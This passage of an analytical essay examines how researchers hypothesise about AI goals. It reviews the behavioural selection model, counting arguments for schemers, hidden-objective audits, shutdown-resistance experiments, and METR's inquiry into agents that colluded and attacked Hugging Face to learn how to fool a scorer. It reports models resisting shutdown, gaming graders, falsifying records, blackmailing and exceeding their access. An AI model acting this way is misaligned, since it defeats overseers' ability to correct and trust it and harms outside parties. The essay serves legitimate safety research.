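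Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris developed this kind of reasoning in their *behavioural selection model* of December 2025. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the Role of the Behavioral Selection Model*, describes it in terms of "cognitive patterns", the parts of an AI's processing that drive its behaviour. Training keeps some patterns and removes others. The model asks which patterns would lead to actions in training that cause training to keep them, and so let them influence the AI once people are using it. It gives three main answers:

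- *Fitness-seekers* want reward, or want to be kept, for its own sake.
- *Schemers* want to be kept because this will help them achieve some long-term goal.
- *Kludges* are collections of narrower aims that together earn high reward, such as flattering the user and writing code that passes only the particular tests it will face.

The best versions of all three behave alike in training, so an investigator cannot tell from success in training which one an AI has. But the investigator can use the model to decide what to look for, because the three can behave very differently once people start using the AI. For example, a schemer might disable oversight when it got the chance, while a kludge would be unlikely to pursue an unfamiliar strategy competently.

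Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that "reward itself" also covers several goals. One agent may want the highest total reward for an episode, roughly a stretch of activity whose actions share a reward. Another may want the highest *return* on its current action. The return is the sum of this and later rewards, with later ones usually counting for less:

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

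Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Suppose γ is 0.5 and an agent can get a reward of 4 now or 6 at the next step. An agent that wants the highest total reward should wait for the 6, but one that wants the highest return should take the 4, because the later reward counts as only 3.

A third kind of fitness-seeker wants to influence the AI's behaviour after training, and would give up reward to do so. These distinctions matter because an investigator who found evidence of reward-seeking could be right about the type of goal but wrong about which goal of that type the AI has.

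Redwood Research chooses among goals that training rewards equally by appealing to "implicit priors", such as a preference for simple goals that apply everywhere. A schemer also has to work out that good behaviour serves its long-term goal, and training may remove this extra reasoning if it never affects what the AI does. In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*, Anders similarly distinguishes the pressure of reinforcement learning from the model's earlier tendencies. He thinks reinforcement learning favours models that seek reward only within an episode, but that the earlier tendencies may favour models that also care about later reward.

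These are mainly reasons for suggesting types of goal, but they can also be weak reasons for accepting one. For example, if cheating reliably earns more reward than honest work, we should be less confident that training produced the intended goal. The behavioural selection model cannot give us much stronger reasons for accepting a goal hypothesis. According to the follow-up post, the model also leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motives, and this reflection might be the main influence on them.

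### Analogies with other trained systems

Langosco and colleagues found proxy goals in other games too. They trained one agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They trained another to reach a yellow line and then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it followed colour rather than shape. They rewarded a third agent for opening chests with keys, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could never use.

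If a new agent learns by the same method and its training also fails to separate two goals, these cases are a good reason to suggest that it has learned a proxy. They are a weaker reason to suggest a particular proxy, and they are little help in working out how to correct it. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels made a large difference in CoinRun, but in the maze, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large area around the corner.

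We cannot infer from these cases how often training in general produces proxies, because the researchers designed the games to produce them. To use the cases as a track record, as Hanson used past successes of analogy, an investigator would also have to count ordinary training runs in which agents learned what their developers wanted.

A looser analogy compares training with evolution. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but people tend to care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. This is a reason to consider proxy goals, since both processes select for behaviour that does well in one environment and may not suit another. But the resemblance is too loose to show what a particular AI wants. Critics of the scheming hypothesis also argue by analogy, pointing out that the brain's language area learns from experience too but does not pretend to process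 language in pursuit of a hidden aim.

### Counting the possible goals

Carlsmith's main argument for taking schemers seriously does not depend on anyone having seen one. An agent with the intended goal must want something fairly specific, while a schemer could want paperclips or almost anything else, as long as behaving well in training would help it get what it wants later. So more schemer goals than non-schemer goals lead to high reward. The conclusion of the *strict counting argument* is that, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

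Carlsmith relied more on a *hazy counting argument*, which concludes only that we should give substantial weight to the possibility that training will produce schemers, unless we have some reason to think it won't. To explain his caution, he gave the example of Bob, whose neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If we don't know which food Bob prefers, this ratio is weak evidence of where he ate, since he may like Mexican food better. Training may likewise favour one type of goal, even if few possible goals are of that type.

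Carlsmith also showed how selection could offset even an enormous majority of schemer goals. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, halving the number of schemer goals 100 times while keeping all the others would leave equal numbers of each.

Carlsmith considered a related argument that training can find a simpler goal among the many that would motivate scheming. He thought the advantage was probably small. In a rough calculation, he supposed that a model uses 1% of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to represent 10,000 complex concepts such as honesty, so that each concept takes up one millionth of the model. If a schemer needs ten extra steps of reasoning out of 10,000, it uses a thousandth of its computing on them. That is a thousand times the share of the model's resources that the simpler goal saves. Carlsmith warned that the calculation might not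 apply to real models.

Carlsmith wrote that people were privileging schemers "as a hypothesis" because so many goals could lead to scheming. This counting argument sounds like a reason for suggesting a hypothesis, and he also used such considerations to estimate how likely scheming was. His estimate was about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human model with coherent goals and an understanding of its own training, if developers used the standard methods of 2023. The argument is thus both a reason for suggesting the hypothesis and a weak reason for accepting it, as Feigl would have expected.

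Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, objected that the same kind of argument would make successful machine learning almost impossible. Their example is a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. Training on 992 pairs leaves the answers to the other 99,999,008 open, so the number of ways to get every training example right is

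19,999⁹⁹,⁹⁹⁹,⁰⁰⁸

Almost all of these give wrong answers to nearly every new problem. If training picked among them at random, networks would never learn to add, but they do.

Belrose and Pope also reported an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to do well on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Such networks therefore exist, but ordinary training avoids them. Belrose and Pope concluded that we should not give every possible outcome the same probability, especially since the resulting probabilities depend on how we divide up the outcomes. They thought the hazy argument made the same mistake, and they put the probability that scheming will arise on its own at perhaps 0.1% or less.

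Their objection defeats an argument that counts goals and treats them as equally likely, but it is less effective against a weighted count. Several commenters on the essay replied that simpler functions correspond to more settings of a network's parameters, so counting settings instead of functions predicts that networks will learn to add. One critic of this reply asked why the counting is still needed if the weighting decides the answer. Another commenter argued that success in ordinary tasks is little evidence about schemers, because an AI capable of scheming could give correct answers in training whatever its goal was. The debate over arguments of this form continued in *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* in May 2026.

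The CoinRun result gives the critics some support. When a few coins were placed randomly in the training levels, the agents mostly learned to pursue the coin, although countless strange goals would also have fitted those levels. But the agents were far too simple to scheme, so the result does not show how a more capable AI would respond to the same kind of training.

Counting possible goals can give an investigator reason to consider a type of goal, but it cannot show that the type is likely without a defensible way of weighting the goals. Someone who accepts Belrose and Pope's figure of 0.1% may still have good reason to investigate scheming, because overlooking it could be very harmful. That reason would disappear if no available test could detect a schemer.

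The schemer type also differs from Kepler's non-circular curves in that an investigator can learn a good deal from it without knowing the particular goal. Schemers can have a wide range of goals, but one that wants paperclips and one that wants staples may behave identically until they have power. Each of Kepler's curves put Mars in slightly different places, so he had to find the right one to predict its position.

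### There may be no goal to find

Kepler could be sure that Mars had a path before he knew its shape, but an investigator cannot be as sure that an AI has a goal. Belrose and Pope argue that people who talk about goals are only classifying patterns of behaviour. On their view, an AI learns many habits that different situations trigger, and people may summarise them as a goal for convenience.

Belrose and Pope compare the problem with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question about a frog that snaps at flies. Small black dots in the frog's environment are usually flies, so the frog catches the same food whether it aims at dots or at flies. Fodor thought there had to be a fact about which one it was aiming at. They reply that the frog's aim need not be that precise.

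Langosco and colleagues tried to make the question testable. They compared two explanations of an agent's path, one on which it is pursuing some goal and one on which it is following a fixed rule about how to move. To find how probable the path is on the first explanation, they added up its probability under each possible goal, weighted by how likely that goal was beforehand:

*P*(path | agent has a goal) = Σ *P*(path | goal) × *P*(goal)

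The method also computes a similar sum over fixed rules. The path is evidence of a goal if the first sum is larger. On a 20-by-20 grid, the method gave a 99.99% probability that a path was goal-directed if it led efficiently to where the goal used to be, and about 7% if it wandered randomly until it met a memorised route.

The researchers had generated these paths to imitate different kinds of agent, so they knew the right answers. They admitted that the calculation soon becomes impractical in more complex settings and that choosing the prior probabilities is hard. For the CoinRun agent, the case for a goal rests on its flexible behaviour, but even a script with no goal got the coin in more than half of Armstrong and colleagues' test levels.

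The CoinRun agent also had two parts that had learned different things. The *actor* chose its moves, and the *critic* estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, and seeing the coin made no clear difference to those values. But the actor carried on through the wall when it could. The agent may therefore have had no single goal.

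"Go right" can still be a good hypothesis about the actor's behaviour, since it correctly predicted what would happen at the permeable wall. Mill would have called the hypothesis a description, as he did Kepler's ellipse. Predicting the agent's moves does not by itself support the further claim that something inside the agent represents going right as its aim.

### When the agent can recognise a test

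Unlike Mars, which did not change its course when Tycho observed it, an AI that understands its situation may behave differently when it thinks people are testing it. The scheming AIs that Carlsmith describes pretend to have the intended goal on tests designed to reveal their motives, so passing such a test may provide almost no reason for accepting that an AI has the intended goal.

Suppose an AI with the intended goal would pass a test 99% of the time and a schemer would pass it 98% of the time. If an investigator considers only these two possibilities and starts with a 25% probability that an AI is a schemer, a pass should lower that probability to about 24.8%. Repeating the test would not help much if a schemer that can pass once can usually pass again.

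Redwood Research discusses "honest tests", in which developers give an AI real control over its own training inside an isolated system and see what it does. An AI that cared only about its current reward should set that reward as high as possible, even if this revealed its motive. But it might not believe that the control was real. Training it to behave well on such tests might teach it to distrust the developers instead of removing its interest in reward.

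*From Personas to Intentions* (2026) therefore recommends looking inside models as well as at their behaviour, and making changes that lead rival motives to produce different behaviour. The permeable wall was one such change. It worked on an agent that could not recognise a test, but the method would be less reliable on a schemer that could.

A successful schemer is also a problem for Hanson's schema, which begins with a surprising fact. If the AI behaves exactly as its developers hoped, nothing it does needs a special explanation. An investigator can still have reasons to suggest that it is scheming, based on the behavior that training rewards or the range of goals that would lead an AI to scheme, but she cannot reach that hypothesis by reasoning back from a surprising fact.

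## How suggested goal hypotheses fared when tested

Langosco and colleagues could move the coin and watch a simple agent run past it. Language models are harder to investigate because they can do far more, can give false accounts of themselves, and sometimes detect that they are being tested. Researchers have still proposed hypotheses about their goals and tested some of them, with mixed results.

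### A goal that somebody had planted

An investigator can test her methods on a model whose goal someone else already knows. Samuel Marks and colleagues set up such a test in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025). They used a language model with a *reward-hacking* objective, which is to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and trained it to conceal this. Four teams who did not know the objective tried to find it, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

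Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and a team that has learned the answer cannot be tested again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, which can start afresh each time. They made 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions encouraged users to become emotionally attached to them, some subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some became much peppier as a conversation went on. Further training made the models much less likely to disclose these behaviours.

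The investigator, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each version and then wrote ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Another program checked whether any of the ten was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each version and each set of tools.

This procedure measures how often the investigator proposes the right hypothesis. A run counts as a success if one of the investigator's ten guesses is right, even if the investigator cannot tell which one. The investigator's guesses included the right behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it used only ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% when it used the best tool. Even with that tool, the right hypothesis was missing from the list in about two runs out of five, so it could not have been tested.

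The best tool had a helper model write the openings of many documents, which the model under investigation then continued. How well a tool worked depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, which they did by training a model either on documents that described it or on conversations that displayed it. On one group of models trained on documents, the best tool raised the success rate to 86.6%. On the hardest models to investigate, which were trained on conversations, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues admit that nobody knows which of their models future AIs will most resemble.

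One of their cases shows how a clue can suggest a hypothesis without supporting it much. Some versions were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. In one group of these, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, and in 8 of 16 when it also had a tool that labels patterns of activity inside a model. The labels mentioned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which gave the investigator a reason to ask about AI policy. The model's answers then revealed that it opposed regulation of AI but not of other things. The labels alone did not establish this bias, since a neutral model might also have such patterns.

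The investigator often failed to use good clues. Some versions cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that merely returned the answers the tests expected. The labels for these versions included references to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. With the versions that grew more enthusiastic, it noticed the surprising fact but chose the wrong type of hypothesis to explain it. It read summaries that plainly described rising enthusiasm and concluded that the model was a flatterer.

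Other clues were misleading. Petri, an auditing program, draws a model into long conversations, and its standard scenarios mostly give the model an opportunity for serious sabotage. Investigators who read summaries of these conversations questioned the model about a third as often as those who didn't. Half of them used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which investigators without the summaries almost never raised. None of the 14 planted behaviours was self-preservation. The summaries did help with models that deferred to users even when the users were wrong. Investigators identified this behaviour in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries, compared with 17 without them. But their overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9% when they had the summaries.

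Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking whether evidence supports a hypothesis is easy, while finding the right hypothesis among so many is hard. In Hanson's terms, good reasons for suggesting a hypothesis are harder to find than reasons for accepting one. However, their benchmark makes checking look easier than it usually is. Most of the 14 behaviours are things a model does, such as flattering people, so an investigator who sees the behaviour often enough can accept the hypothesis. Goal hypotheses are harder to check because several goals may explain the same behaviour. The researchers also knew the right answer because they had planted the behaviours themselves.

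### Why some models resisted shutdown

*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), by the AI research organisation Palisade Research, describes a behaviour that nobody had planted. The researchers gave language models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the model received a message that the computer it was running on would shut down. In 79 of the first 100 trials, OpenAI's model o3 interfered with the shutdown, which allowed it to carry on with the problems.

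The researchers then added an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. Three OpenAI models still interfered in some trials. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed the instruction every time, and three other models never interfered, with or without it.

One suggestion was that the models that interfered were trying to preserve themselves. People had a reason to consider this before anyone ran the experiment, because an agent that has been switched off cannot achieve anything, so staying on is useful for almost any goal. Researchers call such an aim a *convergent instrumental goal* because agents with very different goals would all have reason to pursue it as a means to their ends. In a comment below the post, one of Palisade's researchers gave this argument as a reason for testing the hypothesis of a "survival drive". In an earlier comment, the team said they mostly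 did not consider such a drive a good explanation of what they had seen.

The experiment could not distinguish a goal of survival from a goal of finishing the maths problems, because the shutdown would have prevented both. The original CoinRun levels had the same defect. The coin was always at the end, so they could not distinguish a goal of getting the coin from a goal of reaching the end.

Commenters quickly proposed a third explanation, that the researchers had given the models conflicting instructions. A model could not both solve all the problems and allow itself to be shut down halfway. Palisade responded with more experiments, in which it told the models which instruction took priority. Clearer wording reduced the interference but did not end it. A model called codex-mini prevented the shutdown in 47% of trials even though Palisade had told it to allow the shutdown "even if you have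 not completed the task". In the strongest version, Palisade told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority over any other instruction, and OpenAI's reasoning models still often interfered.

Researchers at Google DeepMind had been investigating the same explanation and published their results in July 2025 as *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They built a similar test, mainly for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which the model had to keep requesting maths tasks and submit all its answers at the end. When it requested its third task, a message warned that the next request would shut it down. They ran 1,000 trials of each version and counted the model as complying only if it made that next request immediately.

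| What the model was told, and when the shutdown came | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, and the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

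The DeepMind researchers counted only immediate compliance towards the 7%, so the other 93% of trials include those in which Gemini tried to save its work or submit its answers early, whereas Palisade had counted only successful sabotage. Sometimes Gemini did nothing because it interpreted inaction as accepting the shutdown. The clarified instructions therefore also told it to keep requesting tasks, so part of the improvement came from explaining how to comply.

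The DeepMind researchers could read Gemini's reasoning, but Palisade could not read that of OpenAI's models, because OpenAI does not show it to users. In every trial where Gemini did not comply after the advance warning, it wrote that it needed to finish its main task or at least avoid losing its progress. In 89% of these trials, and in 33% of the noncompliant trials without a warning, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

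In numbers of trials, Gemini failed to comply about 930 times without a warning and showed suspicion of a puzzle in about 307 of those, leaving 623 failures without such suspicion. With a warning, it failed to comply about 160 times and showed suspicion in about 142, leaving 18. A plain instruction therefore removed nearly all the failures without suspicion, but only a little over half of the others. In the comments, one of the researchers compared this to an escape room, where someone who hears that taking the key will end the game may assume that the announcement is part of the game.

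The last row of the table is the best evidence against a strong survival drive. A model that wanted to keep running for its own sake would have had as much reason to resist after finishing its task as before. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 trials of this version. Gemini's compliance under the threat of being wiped and replaced is good evidence too, although it may not have believed the threat. If Gemini's true rate of non-compliance in one of these versions had been 0.3%, the chance of 1,000 compliant trials would have been 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the rate was probably lower than that, but this conclusion applies only to those exact instructions and that task.

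The researchers' explanation, that the instructions were ambiguous, is weaker than their case against a strong survival drive. They tested Palisade's clarified instructions and found that these worked less well than their own, which they took as further evidence that models are very sensitive to wording. But an instruction that takes priority over literally any other is hard to call ambiguous. If a model disobeys it and obeys a slightly different one, something besides ambiguity must be affecting its behavior, perhaps a habit of finishing tasks that some wordings overcome better than others. The researchers acknowledged that both sets of results were compatible with a mild preference for self-preservation, which they thought this test was too noisy to measure.

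A commenter on Palisade's post suggested that such a habit might come from training reasoning models on tasks that a program marks automatically. The models may go on behaving as if a hidden grader were about to score them. This is one of the hypotheses in which the model pursues reward itself. The commenter rewrote the instructions so that, once a warning arrived, the model would earn points for shutting down and none for maths. With these instructions, telling the model that it would never run again did not noticeably increase its resistance.

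This result counts against a survival drive but gives little support to the hidden-grader hypothesis. The new instructions also made it clearer what the user wanted, so a model that simply followed instructions would have complied too. The commenter had also adjusted the wording using two of the models, and warned readers to treat the results for those two with caution.

Commenters on the DeepMind post disagreed about how much it had refuted. One critic thought the models had recognised that avoiding shutdown would help them do their task, but had given more weight to explicit instructions when they received them. That is still instrumental reasoning, and the critic expected it to grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks. A researcher on the study replied that this reasoning was "narrow", tied to a task the user had set, and that the experiment gave no evidence of a general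 tendency to self-preservation.

The researcher and the critic largely agreed about what had happened in the experiment but disagreed about whether it matters where a model gets its goal. The researcher thought that if users supply the goal, they can also supply limits on it, such as a rule that shutdown always comes first. The critic answered that a model could work out the advantages of staying on each time it received a new goal, and so be almost as dangerous as one with a permanent wish to survive. The trials in the table didn't test this directly, because each gave the model one short task.

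The survival hypothesis remains plausible because of results from other settings. Another commenter quoted an Anthropic study in which most models resorted to blackmail when a company planned to replace them, even though they had no assigned goal and the replacement would have pursued the same ends. Anthropic did not know how much of this came from an inherent desire for self-preservation. It suspected a combination of that, faulty reasoning about what the company would want, and doubts about whether the situation was real.

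The behaviour is much better established than any explanation of it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) distinguishes the claim that some leading AI systems resist shutdown in some situations from the much stronger claim that some future systems will do so when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. It treats the step from the first claim to the second as the real question. It also points out that most of Palisade's results for twelve other models could be read as evidence against widespread resistance.

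The names researchers give to such behaviour can obscure how little they know about its motive. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* groups several findings as "preservation-oriented", including cases in which models protect other models from being shut down. This grouping may be useful for organising the findings, but a model that keeps itself running to finish a maths problem has preserved itself without having self-preservation as its goal, just as the CoinRun agent often collected a coin it was not pursuing.

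### What the Hugging Face attackers were after

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer security tasks. In each task an agent had to use one particular weakness in a program to obtain a piece of data called a flag. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

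The hypothesis that the agents wanted to steal answers was reasonable, because people who cheat in an exam usually want the answers and Hugging Face hosted data from a very similar set of tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reached a different conclusion. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. They judged that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that would mark the agents' work.

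The answers would have been little use to many of the agents. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way, and many agents were already confident that theirs was one of these. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had also worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They did not think this was enough, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would inspect their records and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. They wanted to know how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

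The agents were wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI had not included any such inspection and they could have passed by submitting the flags they had. An observer who knew how OpenAI marked the tasks, but not what the agents believed, would have had no reason to suggest that the agents were trying to fool an inspection. The same behaviour can point to different goals depending on what an agent believes, so a goal hypothesis about a capable agent usually has to include a hypothesis about its beliefs. This hardly mattered for the much simpler CoinRun agent.

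METR also analysed the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. An AI program labelled every motive each agent expressed, and an agent could have several.

| Motive expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts at it | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
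| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the agent was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These figures separate the two main hypotheses much less than they seem to. Since 97 agents expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records, at least 86 must have expressed both. METR's conclusion therefore depends on a further judgement about which motive was primary. The program classified about 60% of the agents as motivated primarily by understanding or reaching the scorer, and roughly 30% by finding solutions or records.

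METR warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent might want the record of another attempt because it contained a solution, or because it showed how the scorer had treated that attempt. If some of the 30% wanted records for the second reason, the figures understate how many were interested in the scorer. But METR's staff did not have time to inspect the classifications closely, so errors could also have favoured their conclusion. The 100 agents were also not a random sample of the 700, and agents that joined at other times may have had different reasons.

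The agents' actions provide some evidence that does not depend on these labels. One agent, which had organised much of the earlier work on fooling the scorer, hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test it was taking. It sent other agents to look, and when they found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. Losing interest at that point would be expected of an agent that mainly wanted to pass its test, but not of one that wanted to damage Hugging Face. The evidence is weak, however, because the agent's record ends shortly afterwards, and the agent may simply have used up its computing allowance.

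Neither main hypothesis accounts for everything the agents did. They often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and only hoped to find something useful to share. Some ran experiments for the group that put their own tasks at risk or were likely to end their own runs. An agent that cared only about its own score would not usually do this. But many of these volunteers had little to lose, because they thought they had already failed after seeing their flag in a way they expected the scorer to detect. One of them still had a very large allowance left and hesitated, but after other agents pressed it, it reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Some agents, though, described their actions as altruistic.

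An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents' training had included cooperation with other agents in certain cases. That would be a reason to suggest the agents had learned a general inclination to help whoever asked. Testing this hypothesis would have required studying how the agents were trained, which was outside the investigation's scope.

### How much METR could establish

METR had one advantage over Palisade, because it could read the agents' unedited reasoning in about 1,300 records. The agents expected the scorer to look at their actions but did not seem to think it would read their reasoning, so they had less reason to disguise their motives there. This makes the reasoning better evidence than an explanation given to an examiner, though it can still be an incomplete or inaccurate account of what drives an agent's behaviour.

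Most of the records were too long for people to read in full, so METR delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the attackers. METR found that the model made mistakes and often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. METR saw no case of it lying but could not rule this out. The attackers had also falsified some of their own actions in about 7% of the records. METR found only small and obvious tests of falsification, but acknowledged that more skilful falsification would have been harder to notice.

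OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, agreed its questions with METR, and could remove confidential information from the published report. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, nothing removed was important to its conclusions. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the fuller inquiry METR wants. That inquiry would try to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and find out whether the developer's remedies would work. METR thinks it could take weeks or months.

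Above all, METR could not run the obvious experiment of truthfully telling new agents that there would be no inspection. If the original agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool an inspection, most of the new ones should submit their flags and stop. If the original agents wanted genuine solutions, or had come to like breaking into systems, many of the new ones should carry on. METR had no access to the internal research model whose copies made up about 95% of the attackers. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model after the incident and restricted researchers' access to it.

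### Suggesting a goal and supporting it

Self-preservation is an easy goal to suggest, because the argument for it applies to nearly every agent that has a goal. For the same reason, the argument does little to explain why one model resists shutdown and another does not. It misled the AI investigator when the planted behaviour was something else, and in the shutdown experiments it could not establish whether a model's goal was to survive or to finish its maths. Self-preservation also does not easily explain why the Hugging Face agents gave up their own runs, though nobody designed their situation to test this.

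More specific clues made better suggestions. A label about AI governance gave the investigator the next question to ask, and Gemini's apparent worry about losing its progress suggested moving the shutdown to the end of the task. Each clue was useful because it led to a situation in which rival hypotheses predicted different behaviour. The evidence came from what the model then did, and it was often stronger against one hypothesis than in favour of any other. The DeepMind researchers' results made a strong survival drive much less credible but did not establish which remaining explanation was right.

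METR's hypothesis about the scorer was at least as well suggested as any of these, since it drew on hundreds of agents' own reasoning and made sense of conduct that would otherwise look pointless. The agents also kept working on the scorer long after they had the flags, which gives the hypothesis some support. Astronomers who doubted Vulcan could look for it again at the next eclipse. A comparable test here would be to rerun the Hugging Face agents with a scorer and tell them the truth about it, but nobody outside OpenAI can do that.
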